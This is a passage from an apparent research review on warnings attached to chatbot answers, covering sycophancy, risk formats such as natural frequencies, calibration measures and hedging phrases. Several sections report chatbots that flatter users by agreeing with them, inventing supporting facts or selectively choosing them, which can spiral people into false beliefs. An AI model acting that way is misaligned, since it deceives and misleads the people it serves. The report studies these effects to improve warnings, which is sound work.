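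Warnings also risk making people discount everything a sycophantic chatbot tells them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic but still, on average, brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence. On such tasks, a frightening label could lead people to disregard useful advice while protecting them from flattery that did them little harm on average. The paper acknowledges that personal conflicts may be different.

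### What a perfectly rational user could do with the warning

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions two people who became more deeply deluded even after they began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

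It is tempting to put this down to wishful thinking. Chandra and colleagues asked whether someone who reasoned perfectly would do better, and answered with a mathematical model. Their user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. She starts out undecided, at 50% each. Every round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two claims as her opinion. The more strongly she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
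2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true claim and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, and the chatbot will invent it if necessary. The chatbot replies sycophantically with probability π.
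4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

A naive user thinks every reply is impartial. When a reply supports her opinion, she multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Agreement strengthens her belief, which makes her more likely to state the same opinion again and receive more agreement.

From these numbers, we can calculate that if she believes the false claim with probability p, the next reply supports it with probability πp + 0.4(1 − π). When half the replies are sycophantic (π = 0.5), this exceeds 50% once p passes 60%. From then on, the conversation tends to move her further from the truth, although the sycophantic replies are chosen only to agree with her.

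An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and knows exactly how it would go about it, but she does not know how often. She realises that a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with her in any case. If she knew π, she would multiply her odds after each agreeing reply by:

[π + 0.6(1 − π)] / [π + 0.4(1 − π)]

This is 1.5 when the chatbot never flatters, 1.14 when it flatters half the time and 1 when it always flatters, in which case its agreement gives her no information. A reply that contradicts her still counts in full, because only an impartial reply would contradict her. She does not know π, so she starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and revises her estimate as she goes.

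The table shows how confident each user would be after stating the same opinion several times and hearing only agreement. The figures follow from Chandra and colleagues' assumptions.

| Agreeing replies in a row | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% |
| 4 | 84% | 58% |
| 8 | 96% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 60% |

A user who knows about sycophancy is well protected against a chatbot that always agrees. However many times it agrees, the user will never be more than 60% sure, because unbroken agreement is also strong evidence of flattery.

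A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is harder to guard against. When it occasionally contradicts the informed user, she learns that some replies are impartial, so she lowers her estimate of π and gives its agreement more weight. She is right to do so on average. But impartial replies point the wrong way 40% of the time, and a run of misleading facts can turn her towards the false claim. The chatbot then supports her new opinion, and she cannot tell which of its agreeing replies would have come even without flattery.

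Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy (π) and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the naive users did. Informed users reached that certainty much less often at every level of sycophancy. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still reached it significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and the rate fell.

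Making the chatbot truthful did not solve the problem either, because it could still flatter users by selecting facts that suited them. This is harder to detect than making facts up, and informed users were more vulnerable to it. The remaining risk was small in both cases, but Chandra and colleagues note that even a small increase would affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

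In the label experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to take the user's side throughout, so π was close to 1, and a perfect reasoner who had read the sycophancy banner would have learned almost nothing from the chatbot's agreement. If the label really failed to reduce the chatbot's influence, the reason cannot be that flattery is hard to detect. The participants must have ignored the warning, thought it did not apply to them, or responded to something other than the agreement itself, such as the chatbot's arguments or sympathy.

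Chandra and colleagues tested no human participants, and their informed user is far better prepared than someone who has only read a warning banner. She knows how the chatbot chooses its flattering replies and keeps perfect track of 100 of them. Real people may also not mind flattery. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became skeptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

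In another respect, the simulated user is worse off than a real one, because she learns everything through the chatbot. When it is unreliable, the best she can do is remain undecided. A real user can read the fare rules, call a doctor or ask her sister what happened. The model therefore shows the limits of suspicion alone, and is not evidence against warnings that send people to an independent source.

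### Testing a complete fear appeal

None of these experiments varied threat and efficacy independently, as a proper test of a fear appeal would require. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer recommended an action without describing a harm, while the impact banner described a harm without recommending an action. The impact banner did not improve on the milder banner, as both sides of the dispute over efficacy would expect, since they agree that adding threat does little for people who do not know what to do about it. This result does not show that a severe warning with a remedy would fail.

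A suitable experiment could use four banners, all of which start by disclosing that the chatbot may agree with the user even when she is wrong:

| | No action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | Nothing added | "Before you decide, ask someone who knows you both. They can tell you what this chatbot has not heard." |
| High threat | "People who rely on it in a conflict may damage a relationship they value." | Both additions |

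Witte's model predicts that the threat will help much more when the banner also includes the action. If the threat works equally well without the action, people probably already knew they could ask a friend, and label designers can leave the action out to save space. If the threat without the action makes people avoid the banner or defend their conduct more firmly, this would be the first good evidence from a chatbot experiment for the strong hypothesis.

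The researchers should also record whether people ask anyone, perhaps by contacting them a week later, because people who say they intend to apologise may not do so. Half of the participants should use a chatbot that gives balanced advice. If the banner makes people reject this chatbot as readily as the sycophantic one, it has only made them more suspicious.

Such a study would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 between two groups. Testing whether the action changes the effect of the threat means comparing two differences, which doubles the variance, so the same precision would require about 1,400 people per group, or 5,600 for the four banners. Adding the balanced chatbot would double that total.

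## Stating the risk in words, percentages or natural frequencies

Most warnings in these experiments disclosed that an AI could be wrong, but not how often. A company could state the chance in words ("this answer is unlikely to be wrong"), as a percentage ("5% of answers are wrong") or as a natural frequency, which is a count of cases from one group ("of 100 answers like this, 5 are wrong"). Psychologists have compared these formats for decades, mostly with medical problems, and found that counts help people reason. There is much less evidence on whether counts help people decide when to follow an AI.

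### What "may" and "unlikely" mean to readers

"ChatGPT can make mistakes" would be true of a chatbot that was wrong once in a million answers and of one that was wrong half the time, and "may" is just as vague. "Unlikely" narrows the range, but people disagree about what such words mean. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people differ widely in what they understand by "very confident". One traveller might take "unlikely to be wrong" to mean a 2% risk and reasonably change her flight at once, while another might take it to mean 20% and reasonably check the fare rules.

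Chatbots may also use these words differently from their readers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values that people in earlier studies had given to 115 terms, with an average of 336 ratings per term. On a scale from 0 to 1, "impossible" had a value of 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. The researchers then had language models answer test questions using such terms, and checked whether the human values predicted which answers were right. The human values predicted this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics.

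One reason for the mismatch is that models often use words such as "possible" to express much less doubt than people do. A reader who gives "possible" its usual meaning may reject answers that are probably right. Duan and colleagues correct for this by learning from a model's record what number each word should stand for. A company could use the same record to replace the model's word with one that readers will understand as intended.

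Words can still improve reliance. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an experiment with 404 people, opening an answer with those words made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) reports that when researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and could more easily tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This result concerns what people believed about the answers, not whether they acted on them.

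### Working out what a flag means

A user who knows the chance of an error can weigh it against the stakes. But companies often measure a warning system in a way that leaves the user to work out that chance. Suppose a chatbot flags answers that it suspects are wrong, and the company publishes three figures:

- 5% of all answers are wrong.
- The flag marks 80% of the wrong answers.
- The flag also marks 10% of the right answers.

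The traveller sees a flag on her answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. It is tempting to say 80%, but that is the share of wrong answers that get a flag. She needs the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Both are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given another, and Bayes' rule converts the first into the second:

P(wrong | flag) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

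Here is the same information as counts from 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged answers, 40 are wrong, or about 30%. Of the 865 unflagged answers, 10 are wrong, or about 1%.

The counts are easier to use partly because they already include the base rate, which here is the share of all answers that are wrong. The flag marks only a tenth of right answers, but right answers are so common that it still marks more of them than wrong ones, as the reader can see by comparing 95 with 40. She also has less arithmetic to do, because the chance that a flagged answer is wrong is just 40 / (40 + 95). Counts lose both advantages if the company rescales each group separately, as in "8 of every 10 wrong answers and 1 of every 10 right ones", because the reader then has to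 put the base rate back in.

Getting this wrong can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the traveller cannot check the answer, and following a wrong answer would be exactly as bad for her as ignoring a right one. She should follow the flagged answer, because it is 70% likely to be right. If she mistakenly thought it was 80% likely to be wrong, she would discard it. Under the break-even rule from earlier, she should discard a flagged answer only if following a wrong one is more than about 2.4 times as bad as ignoring a right one (95 / 40). She should discard an unflagged answer only if following a wrong one is more than 85 times as bad (855 / 10).

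### How much counts help

Doctors face the same problem when they interpret test results. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers but also gives a positive result to 9% of women without cancer. If 1% of women have breast cancer, only about 9% of those who test positive have it. In counts, this means that among 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 without it. Studies have repeatedly found that most physicians do not know how to calculate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

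Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that people's failures at Bayesian reasoning do not show that they are incapable of it, because success depends on the format of the information. Later results support the importance of format. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, report that 16 of 24 physicians solved a problem stated in natural frequencies, compared with 1 of 24 when it was stated in conditional probabilities.

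Most people do less well than those physicians. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues attribute part of most people's failure to solve the problems even with natural frequencies to "frequency phobia", a reluctance to work with counts even when the problem supplies them.

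The people who most need help may benefit least from natural frequencies. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 342 college students problems in both formats. Natural frequencies improved performance mainly among students who were already good with numbers. A company that published the table above would probably help some users a lot but leave many others as confused as before.

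### Is it the counts or the visible groups?

*Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, compares the two main explanations for the benefit of natural frequencies. According to the ecological rationality account, people evolved to process counts easily because our ancestors learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. According to the nested-sets account, counts help people reason through the problem by showing how the groups fit inside one another. The 40 flagged errors are part of the 135 flagged answers, which are part of the 1,000.

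If the second account is right, well-organised percentages should work too. The company could write that 4% of all answers are wrong and flagged, and 9.5% are right and flagged. Both figures are shares of the same total, so calculating the proportion of flagged answers that are wrong is as simple as with counts: 4 / (4 + 9.5).

The evidence leans towards the nested-sets explanation. If people processed counts automatically, those who are poor with numbers should also benefit from frequencies, but Chapman and Liu found that they mostly did not. Sirota and colleagues found that differences in how people process information predicted how well they solved these problems. People also sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and in experiments on this related error, percentages reduced mistakes as much as frequencies did.

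Visible groups may not be the whole explanation. People reasoned better when they could handle a pack of cards representing the cases, whether the numbers were probabilities or counts, and this was not simply because the cards made the groups explicit. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* considers two other explanations: how many mental steps a format leaves to the reader, and how well the form of the numbers matches the form of the question.

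### When percentages do as well

A company can avoid most of this difficulty by doing the calculation itself. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* distinguishes figures that start from the disease, such as the share of sick people who test positive, from figures that start from the test result, which is what the patient has. An AI warning could likewise start from the flag and say "About 30% of answers with this flag are wrong" or "Of 135 answers with this flag, 40 were wrong." Readers don't need Bayes' rule to interpret either version. Natural frequencies had a large advantage in the medical experiments when people had to solve problems, so that result is no reason to expect the second version to work much better than the first.

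The choice of comparison can matter more. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* recommends absolute risks over relative ones, and graphics over numbers. In the example, flagged answers are about 26 times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. This relative risk is accurate but sounds alarming, and the traveller could not tell from it alone that most flagged answers are right. A company could also mislead in the other direction by advertising that its new model makes half as many mistakes, which would be true whether the error rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

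"1 in X" statements are short but awkward to compare. A risk of 1 in 20 is greater than a risk of 1 in 100, although 20 is the smaller number. Writing the two risks as "5 in 100" and "1 in 100" makes them easy to compare. An icon array shows the cases as a grid of symbols. For the flag, it could show 135 dots with 40 coloured in, so readers could see the group and the part that matters without doing any arithmetic. It would take up far more space than a line of small type, so it suits a help page better than a label under every answer.

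*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial, supports natural frequencies for explaining a single medical test but finds odds better for several tests in sequence. In the AI example, the odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 19 (50 to 950). A flag is eight times as common on wrong answers as on right ones (80% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 8 to 19, the same 30%. If a second, equally good checker also flagged the answer, the odds would rise to 64 to 19, or 77%. This assumes that the two checkers err independently, which two similar chatbots may well not do.

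### Numbers attached to AI advice

One small experiment tested whether counts change how people use an AI's advice. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous, first alone and then with advice from an image classifier. The classifier was right about 12 of them. One group saw only the advice. The second also saw the classifier's raw confidence as a percentage, and the third saw that percentage after the researchers had corrected it to match the classifier's real accuracy more closely. The fourth saw the corrected figure as counts, for example "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", followed by how many of those 72 would actually be benign.

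Among people who disagreed with the classifier, only those who saw its confidence as counts were more likely to switch to its answer when that confidence was higher (p < .001). In the two percentage groups, switching had no detectable relation to the classifier's confidence. When a participant and the classifier had made the same mistake, people who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident in their wrong answer on a 100-point scale, while those who saw counts became slightly less confident.

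Yet people shown counts were no better at resisting wrong advice. When they disagreed with a wrong recommendation, they switched to it 57% of the time, compared with 44% for people shown no confidence figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By our calculation from Cao and colleagues' totals, people across all four groups switched to 154 of the 289 right recommendations they had disagreed with and 46 of the 86 wrong ones. Both rates are 53%, which gives an ARR of 1 and means that, overall, participants showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

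The classifier's mistakes help explain this. In one of its three wrong answers, it called a lesion benign with a raw confidence of 94%, above its average of 88%. On their own, 86% of participants had correctly identified that lesion as cancer, and any of them who then followed the classifier's confidence would have abandoned a correct judgement. A clear format cannot make up for a confidence score that is high when the answer is wrong.

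The comparison between counts and percentages also mixes the effect of the format with the effect of an explanation. The counts came with a sentence about similar cases, while the percentage groups saw only "AI Confidence: 72", with no explanation of what the 72 measured, so the explanation could have made the difference. People who saw counts did not report understanding the figures any better. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the result needs repeating.

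Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with the pictures of light and dark cells, shows that a plain percentage can reduce reliance on wrong advice. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure. On the pictures where the AI gave wrong advice, Vicente and Matute report these average error rates:

| Information about the AI | Errors on those pictures | Later estimate of the AI's error rate |
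|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 27% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 35% |
| None | 29% | 22% |

The "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group with no figure, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The difference between the two wordings could easily have been due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that companies should state errors instead of successes. All three groups did about equally well on the pictures where the AI was right, so the figures did not discourage people from following good advice.

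The last column shows that people who know an AI's error rate don't necessarily rely on it sensibly. People who saw no figure came closest to the actual rate of 17%, yet they followed the most wrong advice. As with the general warning, the percentage probably worked because people could check the cells for themselves. Cao and colleagues' participants were much less able to check the AI's advice, since they were right about only 53% of the lesions on their own.

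A much larger experiment on chatbots measured opinions instead of reliance. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots showed confidence as a high or low label, and others as a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a worded hint with sources. High and low confidence both appeared with right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows how far people followed these signals but not whether accurate signals would help them.

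People hardly adjusted their accuracy ratings to the stated confidence. Averaged over the four formats, they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62. The gap did not differ reliably between formats. A confidence of 30% means that the answer is more likely to be wrong than right, but people who saw low confidence still rated the answers as fairly accurate on average. Initial trust was slightly lower with percentages than with labels.

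Other experiments suggest that a number can affect people's behaviour without improving their decisions. In one by Zhang and colleagues, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when its confidence was high, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Where the warning appears also matters. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more, and marking it on relations within the answer made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Some people may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

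### Of 100 answers of what kind?

A percentage is useful only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who interpreted confidence figures in several ways. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

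Counts reduce this confusion because the writer has to name the things being counted. "Of 100 answers like this, 5 are wrong" is clearly about whole answers, but it leaves "like this" undefined. The traveller's answer belongs to many groups, including all of the chatbot's answers, its answers about airlines and its answers about changing discounted tickets. Each group can have a different error rate, and choosing among them is called the reference-class problem.

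Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example were about fare rules, a subject on which the chatbot does badly, and that 20 of those were wrong. The flag works exactly as before, marking 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

| Answers | All: wrong | Flagged: wrong | Not flagged: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 135 (30%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |
| Fare rules | 20 of 100 (20%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |
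| Everything else | 30 of 900 (3%) | 24 of 111 (22%) | 6 of 789 (1%) |

Overall, 30% of flagged answers are wrong, but for fare rules the figure is two-thirds. A company that put the 30% figure beside the traveller's flagged answer would therefore mislead her about her ticket, even though the figure is accurate. Even an unflagged answer about fare rules is about as likely to be wrong as the chatbot's average answer.

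Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases. With only 24 flagged answers about fare rules, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. The company would have to check many more answers to give a precise figure, and start again if a new model made different mistakes.

A score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, would be easier to quote, but it depends heavily on how researchers chose the questions. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the makers of that test tried every question on leading models and rejected those that an AI could answer. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o got 2.7% right, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. Neither score measures how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer to someone asking about a flight.

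The same problem affects tests made up of easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then tested 18 models, and the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

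Telling users that 2% to 4% of these models' answers are wrong would be a mistake. The selection of questions favoured ones that models tend to get wrong, so the models may do better on other simple questions, though they may do worse on real requests that are harder or depend on facts that have changed, such as an airline's current fare rules. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and many users never upload a picture.

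The score also depends on what counts as a success. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on all repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The single-try score is closer to the risk in one answer, but the stricter score matters more to a travel agent who asks the same kind of question all day and needs every answer to be right.

To give the traveller a figure she can use, the company would have to check a random sample of its chatbot's real answers about fare rules and say in the warning which kind of answers it checked: "We checked 500 answers about ticket changes, and 100 were wrong."

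## Warnings that depend on the answer

The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under both right and wrong answers, so the traveller can't tell from it which kind she has. It can help her tell them apart only if it prompts her to check the answer more carefully and she finds the mistake herself, as people may have done with the puzzles in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

An answer-specific warning can help the user judge which answers to rely on. The flag in the previous section's example appeared on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so it would help even someone who knew nothing about airfares. But a system can produce such a flag only if it has some way to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

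### Estimating a model's confidence

Researchers mainly use four methods:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks serves as its confidence. For other questions, researchers can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read off the probability of "true".
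- **Agreement across samples.** Software asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers have the same meaning.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". This works even when a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities.
- **Trained probes.** Researchers record a model's internal activity while it answers questions with known answers, then train a small program to predict from that activity whether a new answer is right.

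None of these directly measures the chance that an answer is true. A token's probability can be low because two synonyms would fit equally well. Agreement between repeated answers shows only that the answer is stable, and a model that has learned an airline's old fare rule may repeat it every time. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), probes often work poorly on kinds of question they were not trained on.

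### Calibration error and discrimination

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

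ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose three chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The last column gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

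| Chatbot | Confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 96% on 50 answers (48 right), 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | As B, but reported as 99% and 90% | 0.145 | 0.75 |

C has the largest calibration error of the three, 0.5 × |0.99 − 0.96| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.64| = 0.145, but this is easy to fix. A company that checked C's record could replace "90%" with "64%" and turn it into B. Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated but no more useful than a general notice, and relabelling its confidence wouldn't change that. The AUC therefore matters more than the calibration error for deciding which answers to flag.

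Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that the AUC is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one study they cite, the average was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. The flag in the previous section was much better, with an AUC of about 0.93 if confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. The table shows how a flag with an AUC of 0.79 would perform on the same 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong.

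| Flag | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example (AUC 0.93) | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 1% |
| AUC 0.79, as few false alarms | 22 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 19% | 3% |
| AUC 0.79, as many errors caught | 40 of 50 | 364 of 950 | 10% | 2% |

A company with a realistic flag must either miss more than half of the errors or flag about two-fifths of all answers. The flag is still worth having. If a general notice persuaded the user to check a random half of the answers, she would make 500 checks and catch about 25 errors. Checking only the answers flagged in the second row would take 117 checks and catch 22.

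A company could instead withhold doubtful answers, but it would also withhold many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. They recommend hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them, so that users keep the useful ones.

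### How well recent models know their errors

Some recent models estimate their own accuracy fairly well, at least on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, calculations and requests for a particular word in a well-known book. Others had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model had to state the probability that its answer was right.

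They scored the models with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%. A company that uses a smaller model to save money may therefore get much less reliable warnings.

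Good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 98%, and it was right 97% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was just as accurate, but its average stated confidence was 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in the previous test, had an average stated confidence of 98% but was right 84% of the time.

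Sánchez also tested models as agents that had to find answers in a folder of financial documents. When the folder included irrelevant files, accuracy on the questions that needed the most linked look-ups ranged from 38% to 71% across models. Sánchez warns that a model may state the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, which would make its confidence useless as a warning of errors. An agent's miscalibration can also affect what it does before the user sees an answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that agents repeatedly have to decide whether to act, gather more evidence, verify results or ask for help.

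Errors are most dangerous when a model is highly confident, because users are least likely to check those answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on one proof task. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. Many of the other models were too unreliable at high confidence for users to take it as a sign that an answer is safe to rely on.

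The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated its chance at 62% on average and settled 10%. Part of this gap comes from the selection, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates favours those whose estimates are too high. The model's estimates for a random set of conjectures might be less inflated. But people face the same selection problem when they let a chatbot choose what to attempt, as they often do.

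### From the model's confidence to the user's

A model's confidence helps users only if they can see it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* compared how well models' token probabilities and people's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The token probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants, who saw only the text, had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

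In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of their internal confidence, and participants' estimates followed the wording. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, which produced the improvement in people's judgements described in the previous section.

This is good evidence that people understand such phrases, but the experiment simulated a well-hedged chatbot. No participant used one from start to finish, so the experiment does not show whether people would learn to rely on its hedges. The models are also old, and there seems to be no replication with current ones.

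The matched wording also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could doubt an answer without knowing a better one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that opened with various phrases:

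| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A developer might treat "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as synonyms, but readers did not.

### Who is unsure?

Kim and colleagues compared hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") with impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). Participants answered eight medical questions using a search engine's AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could also look things up. In the two hedging groups, half of the AI answers carried a hedge. Participants' overall accuracy was 64% without hedges, 73% with first-person hedges and 68% with impersonal ones. Only the first-person group did significantly better than the group without hedges.

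The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer, depending on whether the AI was right.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| First-person group: unhedged answers | 92% | 44% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answers | 83% | 48% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |

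The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. Like a general notice shown only some of the time, it gave no clue to whether a particular answer was wrong, and any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones had to come from people's own efforts. The hedges seem to have prompted some checking. In the first-person group, 34% said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it did not. A hedge that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more, but this experiment could not measure how much.

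People without the AI still did best on the questions it got wrong, and did slightly better overall than the first-person group. This is partly because the AI in the test was wrong half the time, and few people would keep using a search engine that unreliable. Based on this experiment, Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges, but it warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users.

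### Showing where the doubt lies

A long answer can be mostly right but contain one error. The traveller's chatbot might be correct that she can change her flight but wrong about the deadline, and a single hedge at the top would not show her which part to check. Highlighting could, but it did not significantly improve the ARR in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested several ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's answers on 192 people answering medical questions. When words were shaded according to their token probabilities, people agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% without shading. They agreed more often overall but were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.0, compared with 0.9). One reason may be that a low token probability reflects uncertainty about which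 word comes next, which often doesn't coincide with a factual mistake.

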